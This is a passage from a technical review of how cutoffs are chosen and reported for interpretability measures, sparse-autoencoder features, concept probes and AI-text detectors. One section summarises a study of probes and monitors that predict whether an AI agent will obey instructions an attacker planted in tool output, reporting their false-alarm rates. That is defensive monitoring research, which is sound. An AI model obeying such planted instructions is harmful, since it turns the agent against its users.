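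### Measuring whether a label fits a unit

Researchers also have to choose between graded and binary values when they test a label for a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three.

| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | IoU | F1 |
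|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank labels in the same order. Many studies look only at the images that activate the neuron, which isn't enough to tell "pet" from "animal", and you can't tell "pet" from "dog" or "cat" by looking only at the images that fit each label.

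The tests described earlier extend this idea to real units. Oikarinen and colleagues halved or doubled a concept's labels and expected each measure to fall. Halving the labels, the missing-labels test, makes the concept too narrow, like "dog" for the pet neuron. Doubling them, the extra-labels test, makes it too broad, like "animal". Of 18 measures, only F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC passed both tests. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the cutoff changes.

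AUC failed the extra-labels test because it barely reacts when a concept is rare. Suppose that a unit matches its concept perfectly and that both occur in a share r of inputs. After the labels double, half of them are wrong, and F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 whatever the value of r. In the form that Oikarinen and colleagues use, AUC falls only to

1 − r / (2(1 − r)),

because the wrong labels make up a tiny share of the many inactive inputs. For r = 0.001, that is 0.9995. The insensitivity to rarity that makes AUC useful for finding hidden concepts can therefore also conceal that a label is twice as broad as it should be.

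### Graded measures on units with a known function

The pet example treats the neuron as simply on or off. Suppose instead that its activation is 4 for each dog, 1 for the cat and 0 for the other animals. With a cutoff of 0.5, "pet" has a perfect F1. With a cutoff of 2, "dog" does. Correlation avoids the choice by using the activations themselves:

correlation = average of (a − average a)(c − average c) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c),

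where a is the activation and c is 1 if the label fits and 0 if it doesn't. The result is 0.98 for "dog" and 0.83 for "pet". These values reflect both the neuron's preference for dogs and its weaker response to the cat.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the measures on units whose function they already knew, such as an image classifier's output neuron for one class. They applied each measure to every pairing of a unit and a label, and checked whether the correct pairings ranked above the incorrect ones. A measure's result is 1 if they all do and close to 0 if the ranking is random. The results are averaged over ten set-ups.

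| Measure | How it treats the unit's activations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | graded | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | graded | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | binary | 0.841 |
| F1 or IoU | binary | 0.814 |
| AUC, with the unit as the truth | binary | 0.765 |
| AUC, with the label as the truth | graded | 0.757 |
| Accuracy | binary | 0.722 |
| Spearman correlation | ranks | 0.085 |

The two best measures use graded activations, but so do some of the weaker ones. The usual form of AUC, which treats the label as the ground truth, needs no cutoff, yet it did worse than F1 and failed the missing-labels test.

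Spearman correlation came last. It replaces activations with their ranks, so small differences among the many inputs that neither activate the unit nor contain the concept can outweigh the few strong activations. Cosine similarity is sensitive to adding a constant to the activations. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one set-up, its result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, although such a shift need not change what the network does. Correlation is unaffected because it subtracts the average first.

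If researchers draw half of the test inputs from a unit's strongest activations, as some studies of language models do, correlation fails the extra-labels test and its average result drops to 0.661.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that binary measures do worse both because binarising discards information and because no single cutoff suits every neuron. Their detailed results point mainly to the cutoff. Within each set-up, the binary measures count the same share of every unit's highest activations as active. In one set-up, every unit represented a class found in 0.1 per cent of the images, so one share could suit them all. Correlation scored 0.9998 and F1 scored 0.9989. Another set-up added 400 units for broader categories, which have different base rates. Correlation fell to 0.940 and F1 to 0.876, widening the gap from 0.001 to 0.064. Using a separate share for each unit would show how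 much of that gap comes from where the cutoff is placed, but the study didn't test this.

AUPRC beat correlation in three set-ups that used labels estimated by another model. Most of the units tested were output neurons or trained concept detectors, and hidden neurons may behave differently. Still, correlation is a sensible default for judging a label across a unit's whole range of activations. F1 suits a yes-or-no claim better, if the researcher calculates it at the cutoff named in the claim.

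### Features trained to be binary

A researcher can also train features to be binary from the start. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) did this in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* because many sparse autoencoder features have a clear meaning only when they are strongly active. In one of their examples, the top 70% of a feature's activations occurred in Python code documentation, while the weaker ones occurred in a wider range of contexts.

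Their binary version of a sparse autoencoder calculates

output = D · step(top-k(E·x + b)) + c,

where x is the representation and E, D, b and c are learned. The top-k function keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, and the step function turns every positive value into 1. An ordinary autoencoder of this type leaves out the step, so a feature with an activation of 6 contributes three times as much as it would at 2. In the binary version, an active feature always contributes the same amount. The step function is flat almost everywhere, which gives training no slope to follow, so Quirke and colleagues used the slope of a sigmoid in its place.

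Most of the experiments used transcoders, which predict the output of one part of a network from its input instead of rewriting a single representation. The transcoders were trained on a small language model with 135 million parameters. Another model, Llama 3.1, wrote an explanation for each feature and used it to predict where the feature would be active. The F1 score of these predictions was the measure of interpretability.

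The binary features were at least as interpretable as the graded ones in every layer and for every k when all features counted equally. When features counted in proportion to how often they were active, the binary ones often did worse. Both results can be true because a few very active features can dominate the weighted average. Suppose, for example, that 99 features are each active on 0.1 per cent of tokens and have an F1 of 0.9, while one is active on half of all tokens and has an F1 of 0.5. The plain average is 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.57.

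Quirke and colleagues found that, in one layer, the most frequent binary feature was active on more than half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, whereas no graded feature was active on more than 10 per cent. They suspect that information normally held in weak activations had moved into very frequent binary features. The binary transcoders also reproduced the network less accurately than graded ones and raised its prediction error more when they replaced the original part. Quirke and colleagues therefore don't recommend binary features for most purposes.

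The results for a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, were more favourable to the binary features. They had a weighted F1 of 0.80 for predicting whether a token activates a feature, compared with 0.66 for the graded ones. For predicting whether a passage contains any activation, the figures were 0.70 and 0.67. These results come from a single training run for each type, so they are weaker evidence than the averages over three runs for the small model.

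The interpretability scores may also be too high. One binary feature for the word "search" scored perfectly even though it stayed inactive on some occurrences of the word. The test compared passages that activated the feature with random ones, which rarely contained the word.

### The disagreement over sparse probing

Quirke and colleagues also tested how well small classifiers could detect concepts using these features, a method called sparse probing. They did this before and after fine-tuning, which is further training that makes a network with the transcoder in place behave more like the original. Higher numbers are better, and the last row averages the rows above.

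| Layer | Graded | Binary | Graded, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| Average | 67.3 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 69.5 |

According to the paper's text, the binary features did worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards, but in its table they did better in three of the four layers both before and after, and worse only in layer 0. Fine-tuning changed little. Their largest lead before fine-tuning, in layer 9, is less certain than it looks, because the binary average there has a standard error of 3.5.

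Making activations binary can improve concept detection and still worsen reconstruction, because a classifier needs only the information relevant to its concept, while reconstruction also depends on how strongly each feature is active.

The network learns its features with the step function in place, so it can adapt them to the cutoff. The extra reconstruction error is therefore probably more a binarising loss than a placement loss. Some of it may come from the difficulty of training through a step function, because Quirke and colleagues improved reconstruction with a different training method. They didn't binarise a finished graded transcoder, which would have shown how much training with the step function helps.

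### Matching features to concepts with and without their strength

Klotz and colleagues binarised sparse autoencoder features after training and found an advantage to it. A cutoff of zero is less arbitrary here than for ResNet152V2, because the autoencoder has already set most features to zero on each image. They compared two ways of finding up to three features that together represent a human-labelled concept. The binary method picks the feature whose on-off pattern best matches the label, sets aside the labelled images that feature accounts for, and repeats the search on the rest. The graded method chooses features by how well their raw activations align with the label.

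They then used an image generator to change one thing in a photograph, for example giving a bird a spotted breast or removing an umbrella from a street scene. If the chosen features represent the concept, they should switch on or off accordingly. Features chosen by the binary method did this more reliably at nearly every autoencoder size.

The binary method's advantage in matching the labels depended on the images. For everyday photographs, the graded method was competitive in small and medium-sized autoencoders. For bird images, it did hardly better on a trained autoencoder than on an untrained one. Klotz and colleagues attribute the binary method's success to the labels also being binary. A label of "spotted" doesn't distinguish a few faint spots from many dark ones, so differences in activation strength can't improve the match much.

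The comparison favours the binary method, however, because both tests count only whether a feature is on or off. If an edit removed most of the spots and the feature for spots fell from 5 to 1, the test would record no change. Measuring the size of the change would be fairer to the graded method.

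## Whether a cutoff holds on new data, and what a report should state

Researchers usually choose a cutoff on one set of inputs and then use it on others. A probe may rank the new inputs as well as it ranked the old ones but still flag far too many or too few, because the scores can all rise or fall relative to the cutoff without changing order.

The earlier example of a rare concept shows how large this effect can be. The concept has a base rate of 1 per cent and a separation of 2, and the researcher set the cutoff so that 1 per cent of inputs without the concept exceed it. The table shows how the same cutoff performs after different changes in the data.

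| Change in the new data | AUC | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1.0% | 37% | 27% |
| Every score rises by 0.5 | 0.92 | 3.4% | 57% | 14% |
| Every score falls by 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 20% | 47% |
| Every score grows by half | 0.92 | 6.0% | 67% | 10% |
| The base rate falls to 0.1% | 0.92 | 1.0% | 37% | 4% |

A new cutoff restores the old error rates when the scores shift. If the base rate falls instead, the error rates stay the same but precision drops, so the researcher has to decide whether the old balance between misses and false alarms still makes sense.

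Sometimes only part of the data shifts. Suppose half of the new inputs come in a format that raises every score by 1. The false positive rate is then 9 per cent in that format and 1 per cent in the other. The ranking within each format is as good as before, but the AUC for the mixture falls slightly, to 0.90.

### Intended and realised false positive rates

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) compares intended false positive rates with actual ones. It covers four kinds of prediction: whether a request is high-stakes, whether a model will refuse a request, whether an AI agent will obey an instruction that an attacker planted in a tool's output, and whether an agent will fail a task in a web browser.

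Gao set each cutoff at one of the highest scores among negative cases (those without the predicted outcome), to be 95 per cent confident that the false positive rate would stay below a limit of 5 or 10 per cent. The expected rate is therefore lower than the limit. If the cutoff is the r-th highest of m negative scores, and new cases come from the same source, a new negative case exceeds it with probability r / (m + 1). The expected rates in the table come from this formula. For the planted instructions, the cutoff for the 10 per cent limit was the fifth highest of 100 scores, which gives 5 / 101, or 5.0 per cent.

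| Prediction | Negative cases used | Expected, 5% limit | Realised, 5% limit | Expected, 10% limit | Realised, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 69 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Refusal | 372 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| Planted instruction | 100 | 2.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 18.7% |
| Failed web task | 23 | no cutoff | | no cutoff | |

The cutoffs for high-stakes requests and refusals stayed within their limits. Some of the refusal requests had appeared in the training data, but on the 762 that had not, the realised rate under the 10 per cent limit was even lower, at 6.4 per cent.

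The cutoff for planted instructions produced false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (19 per cent), well above the 10 per cent limit. Each case consisted of ten attempts, and Gao counted a false alarm if any attempt in which the agent did not carry out the instruction scored above the cutoff. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the old ones, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been below 0.2 per cent. The same probe still had an AUC of 0.80 on the test cases. The problem wasn't specific to activations, since a monitor that read only the text and one that combined text and activations both had false positive rates of 20 per cent.

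An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. Under the 5 per cent limit, the text monitor had a false positive rate of 2.7 per cent overall but 14.3 per cent on tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging app. The Slack figure is based on only two false alarms, so more Slack cases are needed for a reliable estimate.

For the web tasks, Gao had too few negative cases to set any cutoff. Even if the cutoff is the highest of m negative scores, 95 per cent confidence in a false positive rate below a requires

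m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − a).

That means at least 29 negative cases for a limit of 10 per cent, 59 for 5 per cent and 299 for 1 per cent. A monitor without a cutoff never raises an alarm, so its false positive rate is zero. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than a success.

### One cutoff for all formats or one for each

If scores differ between formats, setting a separate cutoff for each seems an obvious solution. *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides a large test of this, although IdeaLens is a text detector and not a concept probe. It reads an outline of a document and estimates the probability that AI supplied the ideas.

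They set the cutoffs using 80,000 documents labelled as human-written, 10,000 in each of eight formats such as news articles, personal blogs and user reviews. The global cutoff flags 1 per cent of all these documents, and the separate cutoffs flag 1 per cent within each format. The table shows the results on four other collections.

| Collection | AI documents detected, global | AI documents detected, per format | Human documents flagged, global | Human documents flagged, per format |
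|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 73.8% | 85.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Sem-Detect (peer reviews) | 71.4% | 85.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| GEDE (student essays) | 99.4% | 97.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| DetectRL-X (English texts) | 87.3% | 83.4% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

Separate cutoffs helped considerably with the two sets of peer reviews, but did worse on both measures for the student essays and DetectRL-X. On another set of 504 expert reviews, they raised the share of human documents flagged from 2.6 to 12.1 per cent. Separate cutoffs correct for differences between formats in the original data, but not for differences between old and new documents in the same format.

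One such difference is length, since all the documents used to set the cutoffs had at least 500 words. On DetectRL-X, the global cutoff flagged 0.5 per cent of human texts of that length and 5.7 per cent of shorter ones. Across all the collections, a cutoff intended to flag 1 per cent of human documents flagged between 0 and 4.8 per cent. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore report the actual rate for each collection instead of assuming it matches the intended one.

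They also set a cutoff only if they expect at least 25 false positives in the data used to set it. With 10,000 documents per format, the lowest rate they can aim for is 0.25 per cent, since 0.0025 × 10,000 = 25. A count expected to be 25 varies by about 5, so the rate is typically off by about a fifth through chance alone. A target of 1 per cent requires 2,500 negative examples under this rule, compared with 299 for Gao's guarantee, because the rule is meant to bring the rate close to a target rather than just keep it below a limit.

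A cutoff can also be computed from the data. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label neurons in four vision transformers, image networks built much like language models. CLIP-Dissect's inventors had suggested ignoring labels with a matching score below 0.16. But the scores depend on the list of possible labels and the test images, so the paper used each layer's average score as its cutoff. For the four transformers, these cutoffs averaged between 0.17 and 0.21 and kept roughly 310 to 330 of each layer's 768 neurons.

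Reporting the cutoffs and the number of neurons kept is good practice, but a cutoff set relative to a layer's average score can't show whether the whole layer has poor labels. If every score in the layer fell by the same amount, the average would fall too, and the rule would keep the same neurons. Dorszewski and colleagues, however, take the similar numbers of neurons kept across layers as a sign that labels in early layers are no less reliable than those in later ones.

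### A case in which 0.5 was hard to beat

Sometimes the default cutoff works well and moving it makes little difference. Liu and colleagues built a small classifier that determines from a record of someone's computer activity when an assistant should offer help. By default, a language model writes a suggestion if the classifier's output is at least 0.5. They tried different cutoffs with five language models and measured suggestion quality by F1.

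Average F1 was 72.1 at a cutoff of 0.5 and stayed between 70.4 and 73.1 for cutoffs from 0.4 to 0.6. Choosing the best cutoff for each run on the test data itself, which favours tuning, added at most 1.5 points. A cutoff chosen using four of the five language models and applied to the fifth scored an average of 0.4 points below that model's own best cutoff, and at most 1.1 points below.

This shows that fitting a separate cutoff isn't always worth the effort, but it is a weak test of transfer because only the language model that wrote the suggestions changed, while the classifier and the events stayed the same. F1 also wasn't very sensitive to the classifier's decisions. In a wider test with 14 language models, asking for a suggestion at every event, equivalent to a cutoff of zero, lowered average F1 by only 3.2 points.

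Weighting the training data also changed the effect of the default 0.5 cutoff. About 88 per cent of the training events were positive, and Liu and colleagues gave each a weight of 0.15. By Elkan's theorem, a cutoff of 0.5 with this weighting acts like a cutoff of 1 / (1 + 0.15), or 0.87, without it. The result also doesn't extend to the eight other classifiers for the same task. The best cutoffs for different language models had a standard deviation of 0.035 with this classifier, but between 0.086 and 0.396 with the others.

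### How conclusions change with the cutoff

Even on a single dataset, the choice of cutoff can decide whether a neuron looks like a good detector. The 2024 study *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* measured the share of images without a building that activated both of the neurons associated with buildings. Among images from Google, this share fell from 43 per cent at a cutoff of zero to 12, 2 and 0.2 per cent at cutoffs of 20, 40 and 60 per cent of each neuron's maximum activation. For one of the two neurons alone, the shares at the same cutoffs were 72, 40, 12 and 2 per cent. At a cutoff of zero, 80 per cent of images with buildings activated both neurons, but the main results don't give this figure for the higher cutoffs, so they don't show how many of these images the higher cutoffs miss.

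The study then repeated the count on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes. For each concept, the table shows the percentage of images without that concept that exceeded the cutoff.

| Concept | Images | Above 0 | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building (two neurons) | Google | 43 | 12 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| | ADE20K | 11 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 0 |
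| Buffet | Google | 33 | 12 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| | ADE20K | 40 | 26 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| Crosswalk | Google | 28 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| | ADE20K | 21 | 16 | 9.8 | 2.9 |

On the new photographs, false positives became rarer for "building" and more common for "buffet". For "crosswalk", the false positive rate fell with a cutoff of zero but more than doubled with a cutoff of 20 per cent of the maximum.

The study is too favourable in concluding that the Google estimates hold or even improve on the new photographs. Only 13 of 33 concepts had a significantly lower rate at a cutoff of zero, rising to 23 at 60 per cent. The final test showed a significant overall decrease, but that result was likely because the test included only concepts that had already passed this step.

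A cutoff can change how detailed a reading is without changing the overall interpretation. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) applied a cutoff to distances between activation vectors instead of to concept scores. They took one vector from a network, generated other inputs that produce a similar vector, and looked for what the inputs within the cutoff distance had in common.

One example from Huang and colleagues is a small network that adds three-digit numbers, given the input 550 + 737. At the smallest cutoff, all the inputs that counted as similar had a first number starting with 5 and a second starting with 7. At a larger cutoff, the two numbers could come in either order. At a still larger one, the inputs shared only a number starting with 5. Huang and colleagues conclude that different cutoffs give compatible readings at different levels of detail.

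This agreement is partly built into the method. A larger cutoff includes all the inputs that a smaller one does, plus others, so anything true of every input in the larger group is also true of the smaller group. Neuron labels can differ between cutoffs because a researcher picks the best match again at each one. Network Dissection's labels could therefore change from objects to colours.

A cutoff can also be so small that the reading is misleading. At the plus sign of 982 + 347, the vectors for all possible inputs were almost identical. No two were more than 0.0184 apart, so a typical cutoff of 0.1 would have included every input, and replacing the vector with its average had almost no effect on the network's answers. However, the inputs with the most similar vectors all had a first number starting with 98, so a very small cutoff would suggest that the vector encoded those two digits. Huang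 and colleagues look at the distances first and then choose a cutoff that summarises them well. They could therefore choose the cutoff that gives the tidiest reading, which makes their experiments that change activations to confirm a reading important.

### What to report

These results suggest that a report on concepts in a network should include the following:

- The cutoff and its scale, including whether a concept counts as present above or below it. For the same target of 1 per cent, Rajendhran and colleagues needed a cutoff of 0.86 on IdeaLens's probability of AI authorship, but only 0.40 for a sister model trained on the full texts of the same documents.
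- How the researcher chose the cutoff and on what data, with the number of examples with and without the concept. Readers also need to know whether the choice came before or after the results.
- The base rate in the data used to set the cutoff, in the test data and, if known, where others will use the probe.
- Results at several cutoffs, on new data as well as the original kind, with counts so that readers can see how few cases some percentages rest on.
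- A precision-recall curve for each concept, which applies only to the base rate of the data behind it.
- Concepts just below the cutoff, listed separately from those that are clearly absent.
- The activation profiles themselves, in a data file if there are too many to print, so that others can apply their own cutoffs.

The share of detections that are wrong depends on the concept's base rate. The error-margin analysis leaves this out when it uses the 12 per cent figure for "buffet" as an approximate upper limit on how often a detection above 20 per cent of the neuron's maximum is wrong. If 1 per cent of images show a buffet, and the neuron detects all of them, 1,000 images give 10 correct detections and about 123 false ones, so more than 90 per cent of the detections are wrong.

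The invented report below is for the fear probe from the earlier examples. The researcher first tested the probe on online posts and now wants to use it on diaries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cutoff and scale | Fear counts as present if the sigmoid output is at least 0.30 (a score of −0.85). |
| Choice of cutoff | Highest F1 on 1,000 sentences from posts, 100 of them with fear, kept separate from the training and test data. Repeating the search on bootstrap samples usually gave a cutoff between 0.22 and 0.37. |
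| Base rate | 10% in the posts and 4% in the diaries. |
| AUC | 0.93 on the posts and 0.93 on the diaries. |
| Precision-recall curves | One for each source, in an attached figure. |
| Just below the cutoff | In the sentence about the new job, surprise has an output of 0.31 and a cutoff of 0.35, so the report lists it as borderline. |
| Profile of that sentence | Joy 0.71, fear 0.44, surprise 0.31, sadness 0.06, anger 0.03, disgust 0.01. Profiles for all sentences are in a data file. |

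The test results come from 1,000 new sentences from each source.

| Cutoff | Fear detected, posts | False alarms, posts | Precision, posts | Fear detected, diaries | False alarms, diaries | Precision, diaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 0.80 | 23 of 40 | 33 of 960 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 70 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.61 | 33 of 40 | 115 of 960 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 90 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 0.33 | 38 of 40 | 342 of 960 | 0.10 |

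The probe ranks diary sentences as well as it ranks posts, but at a cutoff of 0.3 the false positive rate rises from 5 per cent on posts to 12 per cent on diaries. Precision falls from 0.61 to 0.22. The lower base rate alone would have reduced it to about 0.37, and the shift in scores accounts for the rest. A reader who needs few false alarms in the diaries can see that a cutoff of 0.5 works better there. With only 40 examples of fear, recall at 0.3 could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 91 per cent.

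The evidence is strongest for reporting the scale, the data used to set the cutoff, the base rates and the results at several cutoffs. Without them, readers can't interpret the cutoff or tell whether it is likely to work on their own data. The experiments on new data also show that a report needs to include the measured false positive rate, not only the intended one.

Researchers have to judge how many cutoffs to show and how close to the cutoff a concept must be to count as borderline. The bootstrap range is a reasonable guide to the second, but no rule requires it. The minimum of 25 expected false positives is also a convention, and a researcher who can tolerate less precision might accept 10. Publishing full profiles lets others check and reuse the results, which seems worth the small effort of providing a data file unless the texts are private. None of the studies above tested whether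 readers draw better conclusions when they have the profiles.
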